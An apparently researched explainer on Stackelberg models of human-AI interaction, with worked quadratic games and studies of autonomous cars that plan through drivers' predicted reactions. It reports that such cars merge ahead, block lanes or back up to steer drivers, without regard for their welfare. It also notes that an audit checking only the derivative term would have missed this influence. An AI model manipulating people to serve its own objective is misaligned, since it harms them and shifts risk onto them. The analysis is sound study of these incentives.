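# Robot-led and human-led Stackelberg models of human-AI interaction

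## Background: leaders, followers and the incentive to influence

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice and responds as well as possible. Researchers in robotics and AI use these games to model interactions between people and machines, with either one as the leader. An autonomous car that merges because it expects the driver behind to brake is a leader, since its plan depends on her reaction. A person who demonstrates a task to teach a robot her goal is also a leader, because she chooses the demonstration based on what she expects the robot to infer from it.

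Who leads matters for safety because a leader chooses its actions partly for how the other player will respond. A model that makes the AI the leader can therefore give it a reason to influence the human. Making the human the leader removes that reason, at least in the simplest version of the model.

### Best responses and commitment

Each player in a game has a payoff, a number that depends on what both players do. In some papers players maximise a reward, and in others they minimise a cost; flipping the sign turns one into the other. A player's best response is the choice with the best payoff, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither would gain by switching alone. Neither player goes first.

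The Stackelberg equilibrium applies to games in which one player moves before the other. Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist, described such games in 1934, and the standard example is still two firms choosing how much to produce, one before the other. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) describe the leader as holding a conjecture about how the follower will react to each possible action. In equilibrium, the conjecture is correct, the leader has chosen its best action given how the follower will react, and the follower has chosen its best response.

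*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show why going first can help. One player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they move at the same time, the row player should play Up, because Up beats Down by one point in either column. The column player can work this out, so he plays Left and they get 1 each. If the row player instead commits to Down first, the column player's best response is Right, and she gets 2. She gains by committing to an action that is worse for her in either column.

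Just announcing "Down" would not help her, because she would always do better to break her word and play Up. He would expect this and play Left. So the model needs a leader who cannot back out of a commitment and a follower who sees that commitment before he moves. These are strong conditions, and robots do not always meet them.

### The general human-robot game

A person and a robot do not come with these roles attached. The more general starting point is a game with no leader, which Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets out in a summary of several years of joint work on robots that plan around people. A state $x$ describes the world, the robot and the human. At each step the robot takes an action $u_R$, the human takes an action $u_H$, and each collects a reward:

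$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H)$$

Each player's reward depends on both players' actions, so the interaction is a game rather than two separate planning problems. The parameters $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ are hidden. For example, $\theta_H$ might represent a person's destination or how aggressively she drives. The robot does not know $\theta_H$, and the person may not know $\theta_R$. Each player's total reward, $R_R$ or $R_H$, is the sum of that player's rewards over the whole interaction.

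Dragan gives three reasons not to predict the human by assuming that she solves this game. The computation is intractable. If the two rewards differ, the game will have many equilibria, so even a robot that computed them all would not know which one the person was using. People also do not make everyday decisions this way, so even a unique solution that was easy to compute would predict them badly.

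Naming a leader gets around much of this. Suppose that the human, in Dragan's words, is "taking the robot's behavior as fixed" and optimises her own reward within that constraint. Write $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ for whole plans. Her plan is then a function of the robot's plan,

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

and the robot chooses the plan that does best once her response is filled in:

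$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R))$$

This is a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader, although Dragan uses neither "leader" nor "Stackelberg". It removes the regress in which each player guesses what the other is guessing. The robot's optimisation now contains the human's, and if her best response is unique, there is a single best value for the robot to find. The human only has to respond well to one plan, without reasoning about a robot that is reasoning about her.

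Commitment also reduces computation in games small enough to write as a table. Computing even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player table game is PPAD-complete, and Conitzer wrote in 2016 that computer scientists generally give up on finding an efficient algorithm for problems this hard. The leader's best commitment is much easier to compute. For each follower action, a linear program finds the leader's best mix of actions among those that make that action a best response, and the leader then chooses the best of these mixes. This result does not transfer directly to driving or handing over objects, which are not table games, and nested optimisation over continuous plans can still be slow.

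The simplification requires the human to know the robot's plan before the robot has carried it out, which Dragan acknowledges as an assumption. The robot also takes only the first action of its plan before observing what happened and planning again. This is sensible engineering, but it lets the robot revise its plan at every step, which a Stackelberg leader cannot do. Calling such a robot a "leader" describes how it computes a plan more than any commitment to follow it.

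To predict the human's response, the robot also needs her reward parameters $\theta_H$, which remain hidden even when the model specifies a leader. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer a person's reward function from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she is more likely to take actions that earn her more reward. In the version Dragan uses, the probability of a human plan is proportional to $\exp(R_H)$, and the robot updates its beliefs about $\theta_H$ by Bayes' rule as it watches her act.

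### The influence term

To see what the leader's role adds, shrink each plan to a single number: $m$ for the machine and $h$ for the human. Let $c(h, m)$ be the robot's cost and $h(m)$ the human's best response to $m$. When a robot leader changes $m$ slightly, its cost changes at the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dm} = \frac{\partial c}{\partial m} + \frac{\partial c}{\partial h}\, h'(m)$$

The direct effect, $\partial c / \partial m$, is how much the robot's cost changes with $m$ when the human's action is held fixed. The product that follows, the influence term, multiplies how much the robot's cost depends on her action by how much her action changes with $m$.

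A follower's derivative has no term for its influence on the other player. If the human is the follower and her cost is $c_H(h, m)$, she uses only $\partial c_H / \partial h$ and treats $m$ as a constant. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) presents learning algorithms based on this asymmetry. The leader adjusts its choice using the total derivative of its cost, while the follower uses only the partial derivative of its own.

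In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot drives down a hospital corridor at speed $m$, and a nurse coming the other way steps aside by a distance $h$. The robot's cost is $c = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-1)^2 - h$, which is lowest at speed 1 for any given $h$ and falls as the nurse gives it more room. Her best response is $h(m) = m/2$, so she gives more room to a faster robot.

The derivative of the robot's cost with her position held fixed is $m - 1$, so at the Nash equilibrium the robot's speed is 1, she steps aside by 0.5, and the robot's cost is 0.5. A robot that leads also counts the influence term, which is $-1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$. The total derivative is then zero at speed 1.5, and the robot chooses the extra speed only because it moves her further out of the way. She steps aside by 0.75, and the robot's cost falls to 0.375.

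The slower robot also affects the nurse. She steps aside for it and would step further if it sped up, but her reaction to a change in speed does not affect which speed it chooses. An influence incentive is a reason, within the AI's own objective, to choose an action because of how it changes what the human does. The robot has such an incentive only if its cost function depends on what the nurse does and it accounts for her response when it chooses. It can still affect her when either condition fails.

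The same distinction applies to the human. In Dragan's driving model, a driver who brakes changes what the car will plan next, but she has no incentive to influence it. She brakes because braking is best for her, given the car's plan.

If the human leads and the robot responds with $m(h)$, she accounts for her effect on the robot's choice, so the derivative of her cost is $\partial c_H/\partial h + (\partial c_H/\partial m)\, m'(h)$. The robot's derivative is just $\partial c/\partial m$ because it takes $h$ as fixed, which leaves it no incentive to influence her. This is the simplest argument for having the human lead, but it assumes that the robot treats her choice as fixed, and a robot that learns over many encounters might not.

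An incentive to influence the human can also benefit the human. In one of Dragan's cases, a robot hands a person an object to place somewhere, and both have the same reward, her physical comfort. People tend to grab an object in whichever way is comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist an arm to set it down. The robot therefore influences her choice by holding the object so that the grasp she will greedily choose is also a good one for the rest of the task.

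If a person's response already minimised the robot's cost $c$, then $\partial c/\partial h$ would be zero at that response and the influence term in the formula would vanish (for smooth costs, and so long as her best response is not at the limit of what she can do). In the handover, she is short-sighted and minimises only the immediate cost, while the robot minimises the cost of the whole task, so the term remains even though they agree about what is good.

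### Who gains when one player leads

A leader does at least as well as it would at any Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower's best response is unique. If $(h^*, m^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, a robot leader could commit to $m^*$. The human's only best response would be $h^*$, which gives the robot its Nash payoff, so the robot's best commitment gives it at least that much.

A follower who is indifferent between responses might pick the one that hurts the leader. Conitzer handles this by assuming that ties break in the leader's favour. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) covers the general case for leaders who can commit to probabilities. In that case, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval that is at least as good as the set of the same player's Nash payoffs.

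In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who visibly commits to Rock will lose. This is consistent with the guarantee, because always playing Rock is not part of any Nash equilibrium. Committing to play each option a third of the time leaves a player no worse off.

A more serious gap for robots is that the proof assumes the leader knows $h(m)$. A leader with a wrong model of the follower can do worse than a player who does not lead. Suppose the nurse actually steps aside by 0.5 whatever the robot's speed. The robot that sped up to 1.5 then has a loss of 0.625, compared with 0.5 if it had not tried to influence her.

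The guarantee also covers only the leader. In Conitzer's table, the column player gets 1 at the Nash equilibrium and still gets 1 when the row player commits to Down. But the row player can do better by committing to play Down just over half the time and Up the rest. Right remains the column player's best response, so the row player's expected payoff rises to nearly 2.5 and the column player's drops to about 0.5.

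In the corridor example, the leader's gain reveals little about whether the follower benefits. If we add a term to the nurse's cost that depends only on the robot's speed, she still steps aside as before, because she cannot change the speed, and the robot makes the same choice. But the robot's leading makes her worse off if the term rises with speed, because she hates being rushed past, and better off if it falls with speed, because she wants the corridor clear. The robot's calculation includes her response, but it includes her welfare only if someone has written that into the robot's cost.

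*Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) gives a sharper result for a special case, symmetric games between two firms with a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium. It assumes that each firm's payoff, along its own best responses, either always rises or always falls as the other firm's choice increases. The follower then does either better than the leader or worse than it would if both firms moved at once. A person and a robot are hardly symmetric, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, but it counts against assuming in general that a follower shares in the leader's gain.

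## One game solved with each player as leader

Chasnov and colleagues designed a game whose outcome depends on who leads, and had people play it against a machine in experiments covered later. It is small enough to solve by hand. The human chooses a number $h$, the machine chooses a number $m$, and each tries to make a cost as small as possible:

$$c_H(h, m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

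$$c_M(h, m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

The coefficients look arbitrary because the designers worked backwards. They decided where each player's ideal outcome and some of the game's equilibria should lie, then solved for coefficients that would put them there. Rearranging the terms makes both functions easier to read:

$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - 0.1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}(h - 0.1)(m - 0.7) + \tfrac{7}{30}(m - 0.7)^2$$

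$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(m - h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2$$

The machine does worse when its number, $m$, differs from the human's number, $h$, and when $h$ is far from zero. It can remove the mismatch by copying her, but only she chooses $h$, so the machine can bring $h$ closer to zero only by influencing her. The machine's ideal outcome, written as $(h, m)$, is $(0, 0)$. Hers is $(0.1, 0.7)$, so her ideal $m$ is much higher than the machine's.

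### The three solutions

To find the human's best response, hold $m$ fixed and set the derivative of her cost with respect to $h$ to zero. This gives $h - \tfrac{1}{3}m + \tfrac{2}{15} = 0$, or

$$h = \tfrac{1}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{15}$$

The same step for the machine gives $m - h = 0$, so its best response is to copy her:

$$m = h$$

With **no leader**, the solution is the Nash equilibrium, where both equations hold. Substituting $m = h$ into her best response gives $h = \tfrac{1}{3}h - \tfrac{2}{15}$, so $h = m = -0.2$.

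**The human leads.** She knows that the machine will copy her, so she replaces $m$ with $h$ in her own cost before minimising it:

$$c_H(h, h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

The derivative, $\tfrac{4}{5}h - \tfrac{4}{25}$, is zero at $h = 0.2$. The machine copies this, so the solution is $(0.2, 0.2)$.

**The machine leads.** Chasnov and colleagues do not list this solution, but it follows from the same two cost functions. The machine replaces $h$ with the human's best response:

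$$c_M\left(\tfrac{1}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{15},\, m\right) = \tfrac{5}{18}m^2 + \tfrac{2}{45}m + \tfrac{4}{225}$$

The derivative, $\tfrac{5}{9}m + \tfrac{2}{45}$, is zero at $m = -0.08$, and this is a minimum because the coefficient on $m^2$ is positive. The human responds with $h = \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.08) - \tfrac{2}{15} = -0.16$. The solution is $(h, m) = (-0.16, -0.08)$.

Putting each pair of numbers back into the cost functions gives the following costs, where lower is better:

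| Leader | $h$ | $m$ | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Nash) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |

Each player does better by leading than at the Nash equilibrium, as the general result for leaders requires. The machine's cost is the same at the Nash equilibrium as when the human leads, but only because the designers happened to place these two solutions at equal distances from zero. When the machine copies the human, its cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$, which depends only on that distance.

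Leading does not get the machine to its ideal outcome, $(0, 0)$. If it committed to $m = 0$, the human would respond with about $-0.133$ and the machine's cost would be about 0.018, higher than its cost at $m = -0.08$. To reach $(0, 0)$, the machine would have to commit to a rule that reacts to the human rather than to a single number.

At $(0.1, 0.2)$, the human's cost would be 0.058 and the machine's 0.010, both lower than in any of the three solutions in the table. The players do not end up there because neither player's choice is a best response to the other's, and a Stackelberg game lets only one player commit.

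### Where the influence term goes

At the Nash equilibrium, the direct part of each player's derivative is zero, so any incentive for a player to change its action comes from the influence term.

The machine's cost changes with $h$ at the rate $2h - m$, which equals $-0.2$ at the Nash equilibrium, and the slope of the human's best response is $\tfrac{1}{3}$. So the machine's influence term is

$$-\tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{15} \approx -0.067$$

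It is negative, so a machine that leads can lower its cost by raising $m$.

The derivative of the human's cost with respect to $m$ is $\tfrac{7}{15}m - \tfrac{1}{3}h - \tfrac{22}{75}$, which equals $-0.32$ at the Nash equilibrium. The machine copies her action exactly, so the slope of its response is 1 and her influence term is also $-0.32$. As leader, she therefore lowers her cost by raising $h$ from there.

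Her term is almost five times as large as the machine's, mostly because the machine responds to her one for one, while she moves only a third as far in response to the machine. This is consistent with her raising her number by 0.4 as leader and the machine raising its own by 0.12, although the curvature of the costs also matters.

The influence term shrinks or grows as the leader moves, while the direct cost of moving builds up against it. The leader stops when the two cancel:

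| Leader | Human's derivative (direct + influence) | Machine's derivative (direct + influence) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Nash) | 0, not counted | 0, not counted |
| Human | 0.267 − 0.267 | 0, not counted |
| Machine | 0, not counted | 0.08 − 0.08 |

Changing the leader moves the influence term from one player's calculation to the other's, but the cost functions are the same in every row. The machine's cost still contains $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$ when the human leads, so its cost would still be lower if her number were closer to zero. If the machine started predicting her responses, it would again have an incentive to influence her, without any change to its objective.

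When the machine leads, it allows a mismatch of 0.08 to bring her number from $-0.2$ to $-0.16$. The mismatch adds 0.0032 to its cost, but the part of its cost that depends on her number falls from 0.0200 to 0.0128. If its cost were only the mismatch term, $\tfrac{1}{2}(m-h)^2$, the machine would choose $-0.2$ even as leader, because the two numbers already match at the Nash equilibrium and its influence term there would be zero.

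As in Conitzer's table, leading depends on commitment. Suppose the human has committed to 0.2 and the machine has copied her. If she could change her number while the machine's stayed at 0.2, she would switch to $-0.067$ and cut her cost from 0.080 to 0.044. But the machine would then copy $-0.067$, she would respond with about $-0.156$, and each further round would take them two-thirds of the remaining way to the Nash equilibrium, where her cost is 0.144.

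### Influence can help the person it is aimed at

The human's cost falls from 0.144 to 0.108 when the machine leads, so the machine's influence benefits her, as the robot's influence benefited the human in the handover.

Unlike that robot, which had the same reward as the person, this machine is not trying to help. When the human responds as well as she can to a given $m$, her cost works out to

$$\tfrac{8}{45}(m - 0.7)^2$$

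which falls as $m$ rises towards 0.7. She benefits from any increase in $m$ in that range, whatever the reason for it. The machine raises $m$ to bring her number closer to zero, and a higher $m$ happens to be what she wants.

Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}m$ to her cost reverses the result. As with the nurse in the corridor, the extra term leaves her best response unchanged, so the machine still raises $m$ from $-0.2$ to $-0.08$. But her cost now rises from 0.044 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.068 when the machine leads.

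Showing whether a machine's influence benefits people therefore requires evidence about what they care about, not just observations of how they respond to it.

The modified game also shows how a human leader can raise a machine's cost. The extra term makes her want a lower $m$, so as leader she lowers her own number to $-0.425$, and the machine copies it. Her cost falls to 0.024, while the machine's rises from 0.020 to 0.090.

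### Leading is not always the best role

In the original game, the human's cost is 0.080 when she leads, 0.108 when she follows and 0.144 when nobody leads (the Nash equilibrium). Only part of this ranking is general, because the guarantee for leaders is relative to the Nash equilibrium, not to following. In other games, people may do better by following.

*On the Relative Leadership Property of Stackelberg Strategies* (Başar, 1973) gives the clearest counterexamples. Two players act to change a single number over a fixed period. Each wants to limit their own effort but also cares about the number's final value. Depending on how much weight they give these two aims, the players can agree on who should lead, both want to lead, or both want to follow.

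In the case where both players want to follow, each benefits when the number ends up far from zero, and pushing it there takes effort. If the number starts at 1, each player's cost is $-4.5$ as leader, $-12$ as follower and $-3$ with no leader (a negative cost is a gain). Each player therefore does better leading than with no leader, and far better following.

The reason is that the leader does more of the work. When the leader pushes harder, the number moves further and the follower also gains by pushing harder, so the leader puts in 3 units of effort and the follower 2. They benefit equally from the result, but effort reduces the leader's payoff by 13.5 and the follower's by only 6. A person in this game is therefore better off if the machine leads. Başar calls the outcome a stalemate because each player would rather wait for the other to announce a strategy.

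In another of Başar's examples, a pursuer wants the final gap to be small and an evader wants it to be large. When effort adds less to the pursuer's cost than to the evader's, the pursuer's cost is 0.400 if it leads and 0.326 if it follows, while the evader's is $-0.143$ if it leads and $-0.040$ if it follows. Both prefer the evader to lead, even though their aims conflict.

In the quadratic game, the human's cost as follower is between her cost as leader and her cost at the Nash equilibrium. This ranking is impossible in the symmetric games that von Stengel analysed, but it can occur here because the two players have different cost functions.

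The quadratic game is what Başar calls non-concurrent, meaning that each player prefers to lead. The human's cost is 0.080 as leader and 0.108 as follower, and the machine's is 0.016 as leader and 0.020 as follower. Başar expected the player who processes information faster to announce a strategy first and become the leader. But if the slower player does not notice this, both may commit as leaders, each expecting the other to follow.

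If both players acted as leader in this game, both would do worse than at the Nash equilibrium. The human would play 0.2, expecting the machine to copy her, and the machine would play $-0.08$, expecting her to respond with $-0.16$. Her cost would be 0.173 and the machine's 0.059. Fiez and colleagues raised the question of how players' roles are decided but did not try to answer it, and the two cost functions don't determine the roles either.

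## The robot leads: planning through the human's predicted response

The quadratic game can be solved by hand because the human's best response has a one-line formula. There is no such formula for how a driver in the next lane responds to a car. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) still built a simulated car that leads. It plans by the nested optimisation from the summary by Dragan, who co-wrote the paper. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method and the experiments in more detail.

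### Computing a driver's response

The car first needs an estimate of what drivers want, which Sadigh obtained by applying inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations from a driving simulator. The reward function is a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as the distances to lane boundaries and other cars, and the algorithm learns the weights. All the learning happens before the car interacts with any drivers, so it uses the same weights for every driver.

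When it plans, the car takes a candidate plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ for the next few time steps and computes the driver's best response $\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)$ under the learned reward. To improve the candidate, it needs to know how its own reward changes as the plan changes:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

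The second part is the influence term, now for whole plans. Most of it is easy to compute because the car's reward is an explicit function of both plans. The difficult factor is $\partial \mathbf{u}_H^* / \partial \mathbf{u}_R$, the derivative of the driver's response with respect to the car's plan, because the response is the output of an optimisation.

Sadigh obtains it by implicit differentiation. At her best response, no small change of plan improves the driver's reward, so

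$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\big(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R)\big) = 0$$

This holds for every $\mathbf{u}_R$, so differentiating the left side with respect to $\mathbf{u}_R$ must also give zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = 0$$

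Solving for the unknown factor gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The cross-derivative on the right measures how much the car's plan changes what the driver gains by adjusting hers. The matrix being inverted measures how much she loses by departing from her best plan, and a driver who would lose a lot changes her plan only a little in response to the car. The same formula works for costs. In the quadratic game, the human's cost has a second derivative of 1 in $h$ and a cross-derivative of $-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{3}$, the slope of her best response.

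The derivation requires a smooth reward and a best response that is not at a limit. For example, a driver who is already braking as hard as she can cannot brake harder when the car moves a little closer. The search is also local, so it finds the best plan near its starting plan and can miss a better plan of a different kind. The car then carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

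Sadigh first assumes that the driver predicts the car's plan from what it has done so far, then simplifies the model by assuming that this prediction matches the car's true plan. The modeled driver therefore responds to a merge that the car has planned but not yet begun. Sadigh justifies the simplification by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for a person to guess what the car will do, but concedes in the thesis that the model would not work well against an adversary.

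### What the car did to drivers

Ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, drove alongside the car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded for going fast and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term that rewarded the car for something the driver did.

| What the added term rewarded | What the car did | Effect on the drivers |
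|---|---|---|
| Driver goes slowly | Merged in front of her | Lower squared speed: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left (or right) | Blocked two lanes | Moved to the rewarded side: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses the intersection first | Backed up slightly | More drivers crossed first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The optimisation produced the manoeuvres in the middle column without anyone programming them. They include backing up, which a person would probably read as an invitation to go first.

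In the first row, the added term affects the car's behaviour only through the influence term, so it has an effect only when the car is the leader. The added term is minus the square of the driver's speed, which depends only on her own actions. If the car treated her plan as fixed, it would plan as though its actions could not change this term, and it would drive as if the term were not there.

The test statistics are large, but they come from repeated runs by ten people in a simple simulator. The drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match the simulated driver that the car used for its predictions. Drivers who met such a car every day might stop making way for it.

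The car can have an incentive to influence a driver even without a special term for this in its reward function. Sadigh and colleagues report that it also merges in front of a driver to reach its own goal faster. Her braking is useful to the car only because it opens a gap the car can use.

The car's behavior helps the driver in some cases and not in others. When the car backs up, she can cross first, which she may well want, but when it makes her slow down on an open road, she gains nothing. The car does not distinguish between these cases, because it uses its model of what she wants only to predict what she will do. If the car has the wrong reward, a better model of the driver would therefore only make it more effective at getting the wrong response from her.

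Predictions based on one set of weights can also fail, because an aggressive driver might not brake when the car cuts in. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended the method so that the car learns about each driver as it goes. The car keeps a belief $b_t$ over a few kinds of driver and, as Sadigh and colleagues write it on a poster about the work, receives the reward

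$$r_R = \mathcal{H}(b_t) - \mathcal{H}(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the car's ordinary goal. The car earns reward for becoming less uncertain, so it inches into an intersection or nudges towards the next lane to see how the driver reacts. This identified drivers significantly better than passive observation did.

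Probing gives the car a second kind of incentive to influence the driver, because it can learn from her reaction even when that reaction makes no difference to its trip. What it learns can also make it more careful afterwards. In an example from *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020), the car gives up a merge when it senses that the driver is distracted. The model assumes that the driver's reward parameters stay fixed whatever the car does, so the car has no reason to try to change what she wants.

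### Planning around a fixed prediction

Most earlier planners predicted the human's behavior and then planned around the prediction. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) calls this "predict then plan". The car forecasts the driver's path, holds the forecast fixed, and looks for the best plan that stays out of her way. This makes the car a follower, and its derivative has no influence term.

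The usual complaint about cars that treat human drivers as moving obstacles is that they are timid. If the car predicts that other vehicles could fill every gap in the traffic, no plan looks safe and it stays where it is, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. On their poster, Sadigh and colleagues compare two ways for a car to change lanes near a human driver. The car that treats her as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while the car that predicts her response merges ahead and relies on her to brake.

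The second car, which merges ahead of the driver, arrives sooner, and Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues found this kind of planning more efficient than treating people as moving obstacles. But if the driver does not react, that car is in front of someone who has not braked, whereas the car that merged behind her is still safe. The second car gains efficiency partly by shifting responsibility for avoiding a crash to the driver.

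### A driver who chooses again at every step

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, including Sadigh and Dragan, argue in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that Sadigh's car makes the opposite mistake by treating the driver as a pure follower who knows the car's future path and fits her whole plan around it. Beyond a very short horizon, she could not know that path, and she might try to influence the car herself.

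Their alternative is a feedback Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to one action at a time. At each step, the car acts, the driver sees that action and responds, and both then choose again from the resulting state. This game also fits a replanning car better than the original model did, because the car commits only to its current action.

The driver in this game is noisy. Let $Q_H(s, m, h)$ be the total reward she can expect from state $s$ onwards if the car now takes action $m$ and she responds with $h$. The probability of each response is

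$$\Pr(h \mid s, m) \propto \exp\big(Q_H(s, m, h)\big)$$

so she usually chooses well and sometimes does not. The planner solves the game backwards from five seconds ahead, in steps of half a second. In each state, it tries every action for the car, computes the probabilities of her responses, and averages the car's reward over them. It records the best action and what the state is then worth to each player, and uses those values one step earlier.

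Solving the game with realistic vehicle dynamics is too slow, so Fisac and colleagues solve a simplified version in advance on a grid. A second planner uses realistic dynamics but plans only half a second ahead, and it uses the stored values from the simplified game to evaluate the car's state at the end of that plan.

They tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated driver. In one scenario, the car starts behind her in the same lane, and its reward favors being in front. With only the short-horizon planner, the car accelerates, then brakes and stays behind. With the stored values from the version of the game that lets her change lanes, it first closes in behind her, because the game predicts that she will have a reason to move over. If she does not, the car changes lanes and overtakes.

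Looking further ahead does not fully explain this. Fisac and colleagues also extended the short-horizon planner to two seconds and started its search from several manoeuvres, but it still failed to overtake. At every step, it predicted that the simulated driver was about to accelerate out of its way. She held a steady 24 metres per second instead, so the car braked abruptly to avoid hitting her and stayed behind.

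Fisac and colleagues left the influence term out of the short-horizon planner, which instead alternated between updating the car's plan and updating the predicted response. When they put the term back, the car tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and hit her. In some other situations, the term made no difference. Leaving it out reduced computation and was safer in these tests.

Switching off the derivative term did not remove the car's incentive to influence the driver. The short-horizon planner no longer counted the car's effect on her, but the stored values still came from a game in which the car leads. The car still closed in behind her to make her change lanes, which is influence by any ordinary standard. Auditors who checked only for the derivative term would have missed it.

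The car also relies less on influencing the driver when its model treats her as less predictable. Fisac and colleagues varied her modeled predictability by scaling $Q_H$ in the formula above. At the normal scale of 1, the car overtook, and below 0.3 it stayed behind. At a small scale, the model predicts nearly random responses, so the car's actions do little to change them and she is more likely to do something dangerous. Uncertainty about people can therefore make a robot leader more cautious without any change to its reward.

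The car's behaviour still depends on its reward. In these tests the reward favoured the car by giving it a target speed slightly above the driver's, as well as the preference for being ahead. A designer could instead penalise the car for making others manoeuvre abruptly, as Fisac and colleagues note, and the planner would pursue that objective equally well.

### Who goes first at an intersection

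He and colleagues let the driver's role change during the encounter. Their "leader" is a driver who expects to go first, and their "follower" gives way and guards against the worst the other car might do. These roles are called assertive and yielding here because they are closer to those driving styles than to commitment and response.

The simulated driver watches the autonomous car, updates her belief about whether it is assertive or yielding, and tends to switch to the role opposite the car's. The car plans in two stages, and its movements in the first affect her belief about it and therefore the role she is likely to take in the second. The car maximises its expected reward over her possible roles while keeping the predicted risk of coming too close to her below 2%.

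He and colleagues simulated an intersection where the first vehicle to reach the line has the right of way. When the driver started out assertive and the car did not try to persuade her, she arrived first in all 1,000 runs. With the persuasive planner, the car arrived first in 87.8% of runs. The vehicles never collided or broke the safety distance in either condition.

The result is sensitive to how likely the car thinks she is to switch roles when she has reason to. If she always does, the car still goes first in 78.9% of runs when it puts the chance at 98%, but never when it puts the chance at 95%. He and colleagues link this drop to the 2% risk limit, which presumably rules out any plan that fails when she refuses to yield. Overconfidence has much less effect. When the car assumes she will always switch but the true probability is 30%, it still goes first in 78.1% of runs.

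The paper presents this as promoting cooperation, but it is unclear how the driver benefits. Without persuasion, she went first every time, and her reward in the simulation includes the distance she covers. The simulation also gave her the same kind of role-switching that the car used to predict her, so the results show that the planner works when people behave as its model assumes. He and colleagues list tests with human drivers as future work.

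In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) used a single binary setting to make a car the leader or the follower. The setting doesn't change the car's cost function, which penalizes missing its target speed, accelerating and coming close to the other car. They used two physical cars a tenth of full size, with onboard sensors and computers and no human drivers.

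| Roles | Outcome with physical cars starting level |
|---|---|
| No leader (Nash) | Both yield and stay stopped |
| One leader, one follower | The leader crosses and the follower yields |
| Two leaders | Collision |
| Two followers | Both yield and stay stopped |

Making one car the leader broke the tie between two cars in identical positions, which the Nash controller could not do. But the leader yielded when the other car ignored it and kept a constant speed, because the collision penalty outweighed the benefit of going first.

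The collision between two leaders is the physical version of the both-lead case in the quadratic game, where each player planned for a response that the other did not give. Kataria and colleagues report that the same conflict ended safely in simulation, and they blame noisy sensing for the difference. Their simulation results make this doubtful, because the centres of the two cars came within 0.023 metres of each other and cars of this size would have overlapped. The conflicting roles may have been enough to cause a crash without sensor noise.

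A human driver cannot be configured to lead or follow, so a car configured as leader has to plan on the assumption that she will follow. The two-leader test shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

### Robot leaders that share the human's goal

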